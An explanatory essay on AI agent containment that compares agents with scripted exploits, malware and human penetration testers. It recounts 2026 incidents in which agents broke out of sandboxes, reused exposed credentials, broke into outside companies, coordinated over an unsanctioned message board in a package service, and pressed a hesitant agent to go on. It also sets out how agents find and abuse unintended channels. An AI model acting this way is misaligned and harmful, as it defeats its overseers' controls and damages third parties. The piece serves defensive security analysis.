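# Why AI agents are harder to contain than scripted exploits

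## Containment, scripted exploits, penetration testers and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, such as running a piece of code, then seeing the result and choosing again. Developers usually let agents act only inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent will try. This practice is called containment, and it means limiting what a program can read, change or reach, whatever it tries. Security engineers have worked on containment for more than fifty years, and much of what they had to stop was scripted exploits, attacks whose steps the author fixed in advance. Agents have proved harder to contain, and people who have studied the failures disagree about why.

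A small incident at OpenAI on 8 May 2026 shows the difference between agents and scripts. During a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents stored online, but an ordinary network block in its sandbox unintentionally made the task impossible. A script written to fetch those documents would have hit the block, returned an error and stopped. The agent kept working on the problem for an extended period. Then, according to OpenAI's technical report on a larger incident two months later, it tried to reach the internet by breaking into an internal store of software packages, one of the few services it could access. Nobody had asked it to break in, and the attempt failed.

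### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic statement of what a sandbox must do. It describes a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that someone else wrote and owns. The customer can already stop the service from opening other files. It is much harder to stop the service from passing the customer's data to the service's owner, and such a leak usually leaves no trace. Lampson called the task of constraining the service the confinement problem, and he required that *any* program, including a badly behaved one, be unable to leak data once confined.

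Lampson listed several ways the service might leak data. It might write to a file that its owner can read, or send the owner a message. It might encode data in the bill for using the service. It might also vary its load on the machine, so that another program could read the signal from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson sorted these leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information.

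Total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program, would certainly work, but Lampson thought it "quite impractical" because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. He replaced it with a rule he named transitivity, which requires anything a confined program calls to be either confined or trusted. The trusted parts must then block every channel, so someone has to list the channels first. Lampson believed the number was finite and the job possible, but he conceded that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. He suggested limiting how much information could pass through channels that were too burdensome to block.

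Containing an agent is a broader task than the one Lampson described in 1973, because it also covers what the agent can change and which machines it can reach. The bigger difference is that an agent can search for a channel while it is confined. In Lampson's problem, the service's programmer had to devise a channel before handing the program over, so a channel that the defender had missed did no harm if no programmer had thought of it. An agent might find that channel and use it.

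Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes containment as controlling what an agent can do and supervision as watching what it does. The company had tried supervision by asking users for permission before risky actions. Users approved about 93 percent of the requests, and they gave each request less attention as they saw more of them.

### Containers, virtual machines and network limits

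A virtual machine imitates a whole computer. The *Application Container Security Guide* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes each virtual machine as having its own virtual hardware and a complete operating system, with a layer of software called the hypervisor separating the virtual machines on one physical computer. A container is lighter, packaging a program with the files it needs and giving it a private view of the operating system, so that each application "can only see and affect itself" (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*). But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files and devices.

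A container is a weaker barrier than a virtual machine because less has to go wrong before a program gets out. A flaw in the shared kernel may be enough to free a program from a container, whereas a program that takes full control of the kernel inside a virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor. Operators can put containers inside virtual machines, and NIST notes that many do, but agents often run in containers alone. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest providers of AI services typically use small virtual machines or a substitute kernel, while much open-source agent software relies on standard containers because they are fast and widely compatible.

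Neither barrier by itself limits network access. A network restriction blocks a program from contacting any outside machines, or allows it to contact only a short list of them. Anthropic routes all internet traffic from its coding agent, Claude Code, through a proxy, an intermediary server outside the sandbox that restricts which sites a process can connect to and prompts the user about new ones.

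Such restrictions cover less than they appear to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of Marchand's co-authors work, publishes software called Inspect for testing agents. By default, Inspect gives a container no network access. According to AISI's manual page, *Sandboxing*, this setting applies only to processes inside the container, so a web search tool that runs outside it can still reach the internet. An operator who supplies a custom configuration, perhaps only to change a memory limit, replaces the whole default, and the new sandbox has outbound internet access unless the operator repeats the network setting. Security engineers call this a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves open something its operator meant to close. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* lists developer tools, improvised test set-ups and hurried prototypes as places where misconfigurations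 easily arise.

An agent sealed off from everything could do very little. A programming task needs software packages, a research task needs documents, and somebody has to get the results out. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* adds that evaluators can hardly predict which tools a model will need over a long task. They therefore choose a level of isolation separately for the model's tools, the host machine and the network.

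OpenAI's research sandboxes had this kind of opening. Agents needed to install software, and OpenAI sensibly ran an internal package service so that they would not contact public package sites directly. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the service itself had internet access so that it could download the packages. In Lampson's terms, confined programs could call an unconfined one, so containment depended on trusting the service. Between May and July 2026, agents repeatedly got through it to the internet, and in July they went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also left one another messages in the service's storage, using the simplest item on the 1973 list, storage that one program can write and another can read.

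### What a scripted exploit assumes

An exploit uses a flaw in software to gain access that the software's owner never granted. In a scripted exploit, the author writes every step in advance and has to guess the target's software version, layout and settings. A flaw in one release may be gone from the next. The files, accounts or regions of memory that the attack needs may not be where the author expected, and a flaw in an optional feature is useless if the operator has switched that feature off. If a guess is wrong, the script gets an error or no response, and it cannot work out why. The author may later work out the reason elsewhere and write a better version.

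Wrong guesses do more damage in an exploit chain, which uses several weaknesses in sequence, because each step depends on the one before. If, for illustration, a chain has five steps and the assumption behind each holds independently on nine machines out of ten, the whole chain works on 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, of machines. If the attacker can find one alternative for each step, with the same independent odds, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the chain succeeds on 0.99^5, or about 95 percent, of machines. Assuming independence favors the attacker, because an operator who has closed one way in has probably closed others. Even so, a chain can be much more reliable if something can supply alternatives during the attack.

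A script can also carry alternatives, as the Morris worm did, but only those its author thought of. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, counted over 60,000 computers on that network and thousands among the victims. The appeal court that upheld Morris's conviction listed four ways the worm got in (*United States v. Morris*, Second Circuit, 1991). It exploited errors in two common programs, used a feature that let computers accept each other's users without a password, and guessed passwords, so a machine closed to one method might well be open to another.

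Defenders can block every exploit on a fixed list. The Morris worm's list never grew, and the worm could infect only the two families of machine Morris had written it for. A group at Berkeley published interim measures less than twelve hours after the first sightings, and by about nine the next evening it had posted patches for all the flaws that let the worm in.

Morris's own mistake shows the same rigidity. He had the worm check each machine for an existing copy, because multiple copies would slow the machine down and expose the worm. He expected administrators to fake the result of this check, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. That ratio was far too high, and machines filled up with copies and crashed. The worm kept applying it because it had no way to observe the result and choose another number.

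### What malware adds, and what a penetration test leaves out

Malware, software written to do harm, can add several abilities to a bare exploit, such as the means to spread. Spafford defined a worm as a program that runs independently and can pass a fully working version of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that attaches itself to other programs and needs them to run. Many kinds of malware also have persistence, meaning they survive a restart or an attempt to remove them. Many also let a remote operator see what the program has found and send it new instructions.

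The Morris worm could spread but had neither of the other abilities. Morris designed it to die when a machine shut down, and he could not call it back. When he saw how fast it was multiplying, he and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message telling other programmers how to kill it, but the message arrived too late because the network was clogged.

Remote instructions make an attack adaptive, because a person at the other end can look at a failure and think of something else. But the attack adapts only as fast as that person can work, and on as many machines as they can attend to.

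A penetration tester is a person an organization hires to attack its systems and report which defenses failed. The contract sets the scope, which is the systems and actions permitted, along with the dates and usually someone to call if anything breaks. A tester who finds a promising route into a supplier's network is supposed to record it but not use it. Because the time is limited, if a team fails to get in, the client learns only that this team did not get in during the days allotted.

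A penetration tester and an intruder may use the same flaws, but the tester has permission. Morris had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and argued on appeal that he had at most exceeded the access he already had. The Second Circuit disagreed because the worm was built to enter computers where he had no account or authority, and his right to use some machines on a network did not extend to the rest. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. A human tester who exceeds their permission risks similar penalties, as well as their fee and reputation. An agent's scope is typically some text in its instructions plus whatever the sandbox allows. Researchers have also begun to compare agents with human testers on skill, which is separate from restraint.

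### The agent loop

An agent's language model runs on its provider's servers. A controlling program, often called a harness, connects the model to the sandbox. In AISI's Inspect, the harness runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it.

The run begins when the harness gives the model a text containing the task and a description of the available tools. In the container tests by Marchand and colleagues, the model had two tools, one for running commands and one for submitting an answer. The model writes some reasoning and then a request, such as to list the files in a directory. The harness runs the command inside the sandbox and adds the output to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one run. The first models in those tests had 2.5 million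 tokens per attempt. Researchers call the full record of reasoning and actions a trajectory.

An agent's "escape" therefore ordinarily means that its commands now act on things outside the sandbox, not that the model has copied itself out, since the model was never inside. The results returned from the sandbox to the harness are another opening, and AISI has said that it is considering the risk of a future agent using that path to attack the harness itself.

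When a command in this loop fails in an expected way, such as from a missing file or lack of permission, Inspect can pass the error message back to the model for what AISI's manual calls "potential recovery". This is good engineering, since an agent that gave up at the first missing file would be useless. But it also means that an agent can use an error that would stop a script to work out its next attempt. Marchand and colleagues had both kinds of attacker in one set-up. They wrote a fixed reference script for every task to prove that the weakness they had planted led out of the container. During development, some models got out by routes the researchers had not planted.

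An agent also starts with more access than an outside intruder. An intruder from the internet must first find a way to run code on the target, which is what all four of the Morris worm's methods were for. In an agent's sandbox, Marchand and colleagues point out, code execution is "granted by design", and in most of their tasks the agent even had full administrator rights inside the container. The agent is already past the firewalls and login screens meant to keep outsiders from running code, so only the sandbox boundary is left to contain it. Their agents were instructed to escape, while the one on 8 May had been given a spreadsheet to fill in.

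There are three common explanations for why agents are hard to contain. The first is that agents are a new kind of attacker because they can reason. The second is that weak security engineering leaves openings that any competent intruder would use. The third is that training and task design can reward an agent for pressing on when it should stop. OpenAI's accounts of the July incident include elements of all three. The explanations differ on five points: whether agents find ways out that nobody listed, what longer runs and larger budgets add, how agents compare with human penetration testers, whether an agent stops when it sees that it is out of bounds, and whether stronger isolation holds.

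## The view that a reasoning agent is a new kind of adversary

A threat model is a defender's account of who might attack and what they could do. After its agents broke out of their sandboxes in July 2026, OpenAI argued that organizations should no longer assume in their threat models that a sophisticated attack needs a person directing it throughout, follows its steps in order, and can grow only as large as human attackers can keep track of.

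Defenders may rely on these assumptions more than they realize. If a person has to direct an attack, defenders can look for the traffic between the malware and its operator and cut it off. If the steps come in order, stopping one stops the attack. If attackers have limited attention, a small hole in an unimportant system is probably safe because nobody will spend time on it. Greenblatt (2026), of the research organization Redwood Research, reports that in July about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 of them joined an attack that no human had directed.

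The part of OpenAI's argument most relevant to containment is its warning that agents can join flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that nobody sees when assessing each weakness separately, as security teams often do. A review that finds thirty minor weaknesses has thirty items to grade, but these form 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. A human attacker tries the few combinations that look promising, while agents can try many more and share what they find with one another.

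Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that tests AI models, investigated the incident with Greenblatt and takes the view further. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months. The argument is partly about training, because Cotra made it conditional on those agents having the same motivations as the ones in July.

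OpenAI's version raises a different doubt, because a company whose sandbox has just failed has an obvious interest in describing whatever got out as unprecedented. But OpenAI limited its claim. It conceded that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that old fundamentals, such as giving each program the fewest permissions it needs, matter as much as ever. The defensible view is therefore the fairly narrow one that an agent has several abilities a script lacks, and that each of them removes something defenders had been counting on.

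### What each ability takes from the defender

An agent can learn from failure because it can read error messages, which usually reveal something about the system. Suppose a target could be set up in any of eight equally likely ways. A script written for one of them works one time in eight, while an agent whose checks each rule out half the remaining possibilities can identify the setup in three checks. An agent can also read the manual for a product it has never met, so an unusual system gives less protection than it used to. Agents sometimes misread things, as in July, when some of them studied the published paper and code for the test they were taking and drew the wrong conclusion about how OpenAI would grade them.

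Agents can also use language to deceive people. Staff have long relied on bad grammar and odd phrasing to spot fraudulent emails. In its February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers using models to imitate a target organization's tone and language, and to hold a believable conversation over several messages before sending anything harmful.

More recently, attackers have also begun writing to AI systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes one malware family that carries text meant to get it past AI security tools, and another that prompts AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search it for secrets. Agents can also sway each other. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after recognizing it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the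 message board with a six-minute deadline. A defender who uses an AI model as a guard therefore has to consider what an attacker might write to it.

An agent's ability to write code matters because defenders often rely on an attacker lacking tools. Operators strip a sandbox of everything the task does not need, partly so that an intruder finds nothing useful there. This works well against someone who has to bring tools in from outside, but an agent can write the missing tool itself, and a sandbox for programming tasks has to let it run what it writes. On 26 May 2026, during research work, an agent wrote a small program for relaying web traffic and set it up on an outside hosting service. OpenAI has found no evidence linking that work to the July intrusion. New code also gets past defenses that only check for known files, though not necessarily those that monitor what a program does.

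Tool use probably weakens containment the most, because an agent can use a permitted service in a way nobody intended. Access controls check who is making a request and which operation they want, but not why they want it. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note asking for it in the internal package service. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for that service so that they could install software, and the agents did not need to exploit a vulnerability to use it as a message board.

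In another training task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a mock social media site and make it show a particular update time, though the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, and used them to change the time. Approving a list of services does not mean approving everything that someone could do with them.

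Because an agent can plan, blocking its current route may not end its attempt. On 13 May an agent with internet access needed the same protein file. It searched by file name, digital fingerprint and sequence, and in public source code, but found nothing. It then inferred that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and searched there, using a login credential that someone had left publicly exposed.

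An agent can also backtrack. If the fifth step of an attack fails, what the agent learned may show that it made a mistake at the second. To backtrack, it needs a record of what it has tried and what still looks possible, and attackers have begun to provide one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 describes a suspected China-linked group that gave an agent a memory system for tracking a target's exposed systems, so that it could switch between scanning tools based on its own reasoning.

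### Why the abilities are worth more together

These abilities depend on one another. An agent that could write code but not understand an error message would build a tool for the wrong system, and even if it understood the message, it could not build the tool it needed without being able to write code. Planning is of little use when an attacker has only one thing to try.

Extending the earlier exploit-chain calculation shows roughly how much an agent gains from having alternatives at each step. A script with six steps, each resting on an independent assumption that holds 80 percent of the time, succeeds 0.8^6, or about 26 percent, of the time. Suppose an agent has three independent ways of doing each step, each no more reliable than the script's. It fails at a step only if all three fail, which happens 0.2^3, or 0.8 percent, of the time. It therefore completes all six steps (1 - 0.2^3)^6,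 or about 95 percent, of the time.

Combining the abilities raises the success rate by more than the sum of their separate gains, because getting past one step helps little if the attack fails at the next. With the same numbers, suppose that finding alternatives takes language at two of the six steps, code generation at two more, and an unintended use of a tool at the last two. An attacker with only one of these abilities has three ways through two steps and one way through the other four. It succeeds 0.992^2 × 0.8^4, or about 40 percent, of the time, which is 14 percentage points better than the script. Three separate gains of that size would total 42 points, but an attacker with all three abilities gains 69.

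This depends heavily on the alternatives being independent, and in practice they often fail for the same reason. Three ways of contacting an outside server are no better than one if the sandbox has no network connection. We can allow for this by including some chance at each step that a shared obstacle blocks all three ways, and adjusting the remaining odds so that each way alone still works 80 percent of the time.

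| Chance that a shared obstacle blocks all three ways at a step | Agent gets through one step | Agent gets through all six |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2% | 95% |
| 5% | 94.6% | 72% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 53% |
| 15% | 85.0% | 38% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 26% |

If a shared obstacle blocks every alternative at one step in twenty, the agent's success rate falls from 95 percent to 72 percent. Adding alternatives barely helps, because even with an unlimited number of ways to do each step, the agent would succeed only 0.95^6, or about 74 percent, of the time. In the bottom row, the alternatives always fail together, so the agent does no better than the script.

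So how much an agent gains from its abilities depends a good deal on what the defender has built. Patching a flaw removes one alternative, while cutting a network connection removes every alternative that needed the network. OpenAI applies the same reasoning when it recommends several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another, so that agents have to defeat all of them at once. Two independent barriers that each stop 90 percent of attempts let 1 percent through, but they let 10 percent through if a single flaw opens both.

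The calculation also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. The agent in the example fails about one and a half times per run on average, and each failure gives the defender a chance to notice it. If the defender caught half of these failures and ended the run each time, the agent's success rate would fall from 95 percent to about 49 percent. A script gives the defender fewer chances because it stops at its first failure.

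### Malware that calls a language model

Some malware now queries a language model while running, which puts it somewhere between a script and an agent. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first sightings of such malware. The clearest example was a program it tracks as PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian state-backed hackers used against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had already reported the program under another name. PROMPTSTEAL carried plain-English requests for commands, rather than the ready-written commands that ordinary malware carries. It sent these requests to a model hosted online, asking for commands that would collect information about the computer and copy documents from it, and, in the words of Google's analysts, "blindly executed" the commands that came back.

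The model wrote the commands, but the hackers had already decided what PROMPTSTEAL would do and in what order. Google's account mentions no step in which the model saw whether its commands had worked. Without that feedback, the malware could not adjust after a command failed. A second program, PROMPTFLUX, was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code, hourly in one version, so that antivirus software would not recognize it. PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. Its rewriting function was switched off, and it could not yet compromise a device or network. Of the five malware families on Google's list, analysts had seen three in real operations and classed the other two as experimental.

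By February 2026 Google had also reported HONESTCUE, malware that sends Gemini a fixed request and receives source code for downloading and running more malware. Its author, too, had set the plan in advance. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged at the time that such techniques had produced no "revolutionary paradigm shifts".

PromptSpy, Android malware that the security company ESET discovered in February 2026, has the feedback that PROMPTSTEAL lacked. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, receives an instruction to tap or swipe, and carries it out. According to WeLiveSecurity, ESET's research site, the program repeats these steps until the model confirms that the job is done. This is a simple version of the agent loop. Because the model receives a description of the current screen, the malware's author doesn't have to know in advance where each button will be,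 as the author of a script would. Computer Weekly quotes ESET's Lukáš Štefanko as saying that attackers could adapt in this way to "more or less any device".

PromptSpy uses the loop only to keep itself running on the phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the developers probably intended broader uses, because the program supplies the goal separately from the rest of the request and could supply a different one. But ESET had not seen the program on any customer's device, and Help Net Security's *PromptSpy* says it may have been only a proof of concept.

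In September 2026, security researchers at Cisco Talos described CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that leaves more of the decisions to AI models. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), it consults four models before choosing its next action on an infected computer, and can carry on if one of them is unavailable. It has no built-in way for a human operator to send it commands. Talos could not determine whether anyone had used it against a real target.

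Malware of this kind remains rare. Ryan Fetterman of Cisco Talos expected a boom after the first reports, but about a year later could find only around nine named families, some of them research projects. Fetterman's new tracking tool then found about twenty more examples. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) examined 405 samples that involved AI in some way, including some that merely borrowed an AI company's name. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by McBroom's employer, the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. McBroom argues that AI changes how someone writes the code but not how the code behaves when it runs, so detection based on behavior still works.

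Palo Alto Networks sells that detection and can count only the malware its products detected. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that adding a model to malware makes it a new kind of adversary, and they fit the calculation above better. If a program gets its commands from a model but gets no feedback on their results, the model varies the wording of each step without giving the program other steps to try when one fails.

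Attackers have had more success running agents from their own systems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, succeeding in a few cases. MSSP Alert's *Google* says that agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points for each target. The agents were not fully autonomous, but they needed far less than continuous human direction. An agent run this way can see its results and use ordinary attack tools. It also does not have to fit inside a small program that calls an AI service from the victim's machine, where a defender might see the call.

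Such cases multiplied during 2026. CyberInsider's report on Google's third-quarter analysis described systems that scan targets and troubleshoot their own failures, and one criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in under six hours. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered guidance against "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who had adopted agent software made for penetration testing. By mid-November, the latest edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous groups of agents. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, called the July incident a preview of what a typical attacker will be able to do within months.

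### What earlier programs could search

A skeptic can object that programs searched for ways into computers long before language models could write code. An automated planner, for example, takes a list of actions, each with its required conditions and effects, and looks for a sequence that reaches a goal. It backtracks and keeps many possibilities open more reliably than any language model does. With twenty actions to choose from, there are 20^6, or 64 million, possible sequences of six, so the planner's author cannot know in advance which one it will pick.

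But all 64 million of those sequences are built from the same twenty actions. A defender who makes one action impossible blocks every sequence that uses it, and the planner cannot invent a new action. Someone also has to describe the target to the planner in terms it can use. An agent, by contrast, can read an unfamiliar service's manual and write a program that makes the service do something it was never meant to do, which gives the agent a new action during the attack.

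The Cyber Grand Challenge is harder to reconcile with the new-adversary view. DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched it in 2013 as a contest for systems that could find, exploit and repair software flaws without human help. Brumley (2018), whose company built the winner, recalls that DARPA wanted to combine the speed and scale of automation with reasoning better than that of human experts. More than a hundred groups entered, and seven systems reached the final in August 2016. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. DARPA (2016) declared that the contest had achieved its main aim of proving that defense at machine speed was possible.

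These systems did more than follow a script. Computerworld reported that over 96 rounds they found bugs in programs they had never seen and created patches for them. TechBeacon reported that one finalist, Xandra, found something the contest's designers did not know about. A language model is therefore not needed to find a flaw nobody had listed. According to lecture slides from ISSISP, a 2017 summer school on information security, the systems found and patched several famous flaws in under five minutes but missed many others.

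The systems had a very small space to search. DARPA limited the contest programs to seven system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and kept the programs from sharing memory. To score an attack, a system had to produce input that compromised a program, which a referee could check automatically. A system could therefore try huge numbers of inputs and always detect whether one had worked. It did not have to read a manual, guess what a network was for, or persuade anyone.

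Mayhem then played against human teams at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, which had adopted the same restricted format so that the machine could take part. It was ahead of some human teams earlier in the contest but finished last, less than 2 percent behind the next team. Computerworld noted beforehand that people were still thought to be better at strategy and intuition.

Such systems were also poorly suited to finding places where a program contradicts its own security rules. Fuzzing, a standard automated technique for finding bugs, feeds a program large amounts of unexpected input and watches for crashes. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a zero-day (a flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it) that criminals had almost certainly found with a model's help. Exploiting it didn't cause a crash. The programmer had written in an exception that contradicted a security rule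 enforced elsewhere in the program, and spotting the problem required understanding what the rule was for. Google's analysts think language models are good at catching such contradictions because they can, in effect, read the developer's intent. They add that the models still struggle with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

This answers the objection fairly well, but it also partly supports the skeptic. An agent's commands also reach the machine as system calls, and its operator could in principle allow only a handful of them, as DARPA did. The agent would then be nearly as restricted as Mayhem was. But Linux offers more than three hundred system calls, and ordinary software depends on many of them. Useful work also tends to require some service outside the sandbox, and nobody has a complete list of what such a service can do.

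## The view that ordinary security engineering still decides the outcome

Many security engineers accept that agents have these abilities but doubt that the abilities explain what happened in 2026. In their view, the containment was weak. An agent doesn't need to be able to find many ways out if somebody has left the network connected, and a competent human intruder would have used the same openings.

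In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, Ross McKerchar called OpenAI's July incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story". The agents exploited a flaw, stole login details and reused them to move between systems, as human intruders have done for decades. McKerchar therefore thinks it makes little difference to a defender whether a person or a model is attacking.

McKerchar recommends three long-standing disciplines. The first is blocking the techniques that exploits rely on, rather than racing to patch flaws one at a time, because blocking a technique can also stop a zero-day. The second is guarding logins closely, since a stolen login is as useful to an agent as to a person. The third is reducing the attack surface, meaning the parts of a system that an attacker can reach. McKerchar works for Sophos, which sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in this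 advice. It should therefore be judged against the details of the incidents, which mostly support it.

His claim about detection has weaker support, since even a loud attack can go unnoticed if nobody is monitoring for it. McKerchar notes that the July attack was loud and that existing tools caught it. He expects agents to find stealth difficult, because little public material teaches it and training on coding tasks doesn't reward it. But that month Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organizations. It could reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

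### How OpenAI's defenses failed

The day after OpenAI's first disclosure, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek said he believed that a freely downloadable model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have broken out in the same way. He did not report a test of this. In the same remark, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Ptacek said the incident was surprising "only" because people assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. According to the security blog rud.is, the sandbox apparently had a single layer of isolation, so one zero-day was enough to get through it.

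OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents. According to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), an essay by Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to the improvised message board in late May and did nothing. The security team acted only on 4 and 5 July, when the agents sent so much traffic that the package service crashed. The team rebuilt the server without patching an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July the agents had administrator rights on a research cluster and were reading secrets stored in the cloud.

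Another warning came in between, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Alderson quotes OpenAI's own report of the alert in *AI safety vs security*. Two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, responders had traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and recognized that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the wider network.

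Ordinary security failures are enough to explain those seven weeks. A security team that ignores an intruder in May and leaves a known flaw unpatched in July would probably fail to stop a patient human too. The first break-out is harder to explain this way, because the package service had a flaw that nobody could yet have patched. Better engineering could have added another barrier behind the service, but could not have guaranteed that the service itself would be secure.

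### What failed in each case

Most of the year's other disclosures involved less than that. They fall into three groups, based on how the agent reached systems outside its test or task.

| Case | How the agent reached outside systems | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, disclosed in July 2026 | Internet access left open by mistake | Broke into three organizations |
| Meta, disclosed in August | Internet access left open by mistake | Broke into one company |
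| Google, disclosed in September | Internet access left open by mistake | Broke into three companies |
| Australian gym-booking agent, reported in August | Access granted on purpose | Cancelled a stranger's reservation |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, disclosed in April | Exploit developed by the model | Emailed a researcher and posted details of the exploit online |
| OpenAI, disclosed in July | Previously unknown flaw exploited | Broke into Hugging Face |

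The gym and Mythos Preview cases come from a review by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group. In the Mythos Preview case, a simulated user had asked the model to get out, but nobody had asked it to publish its method. The review also covers a July incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a later Anthropic model attacked a real open-source project. That model also got around some network controls, so the incident does not fit neatly into one group.

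Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. In a statement quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Meta blamed Irregular, an outside testing company, for a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. Muse Spark then exploited a vulnerability in the other company's systems and, according to The Information, which first reported the incident, made changes inside them. Irregular replied that the incident "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

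Google's case happened in May but became public only in September. Irregular had given Gemini a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve information from a fictional company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the company shared its name with a real one and that Gemini had unintended internet access. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's system, and used login details from a public repository to enter systems at two others. It stopped once it recognized that the companies were real.

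Google had not disclosed the break-ins earlier because, according to its security engineering chief Heather Adkins, "the model acted appropriately". Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that Gemini reportedly took no information from any of the three companies. That fairly describes how Gemini stopped, but it had already entered all three without permission, and nothing in the test environment had prevented it.

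Irregular says that the same problem in its test environment lay behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents. Break-ins at up to seven organizations therefore came from one fault at one contractor, so they do little to show that three companies' sandboxes failed independently. They are still good evidence for the view that ordinary security engineering decides the outcome, since a working check on whether the test machines could reach the internet could have prevented all of them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists that check among the measures the company and Irregular had missed.

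Responsibility for the fault is less clear. Meta called it Irregular's misconfiguration, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and so had different ideas about how to run tests that typically had internet access. "Left open by mistake" may therefore not be quite accurate, since what one party considered a mistake may have been normal practice for another.

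Press coverage often called all of these cases escapes. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the break-ins to a misconfiguration, despite its title. Moody, writing for Techdirt, objected to calling agents "rogue" but still described the year's main incidents as agents "evading containment". A program escapes a sandbox by defeating something meant to hold it in. Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models reached the internet without defeating any such barrier, though they then defeated other people's defenses.

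The word matters because each case needs a different repair. An operator who has left a connection open must find and close it, and strengthening other barriers will not help. If an agent has exploited an unknown flaw, the operator needs a second barrier without the same flaw. If an agent has misused access that somebody gave it, the operator needs to restrict that access.

### Controls that work against any attacker

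The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that limiting what a model may do doesn't require a list of particular attacks, provided something outside the model enforces the limit. The case for ordinary security engineering rests on this difference from defenses that recognize attacks, which do need such a list.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. The server checks whether the account making a request may perform that action, and the result is the same whether a script, a person or an agent sent the request. A login that could only download software from OpenAI's package service would have left the agents without their message board, at least until they found a flaw in the service.

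Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed kinds of traffic between them. If a company has 1,000 machines on an undivided network, an intruder who gets into one may be able to reach them all. If the company splits them into ten zones of 100, and the intruder has a 10 percent chance of crossing into each of the other nine, the expected number of exposed machines falls to 190 (100 + 9 × 100 × 0.1). Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* traces this approach to malware defense, where about a decade ago defenders gave up trying to stop every malicious program and began planning for some to get in.

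The attacker's skill still matters in this example. If an agent is good enough at finding flaws in the barriers to cross each one half the time, the expected number of exposed machines rises to 550. Some attackers find flaws more easily than others in the software that enforces the rule against crossing, even though the rule itself is the same for every attacker.

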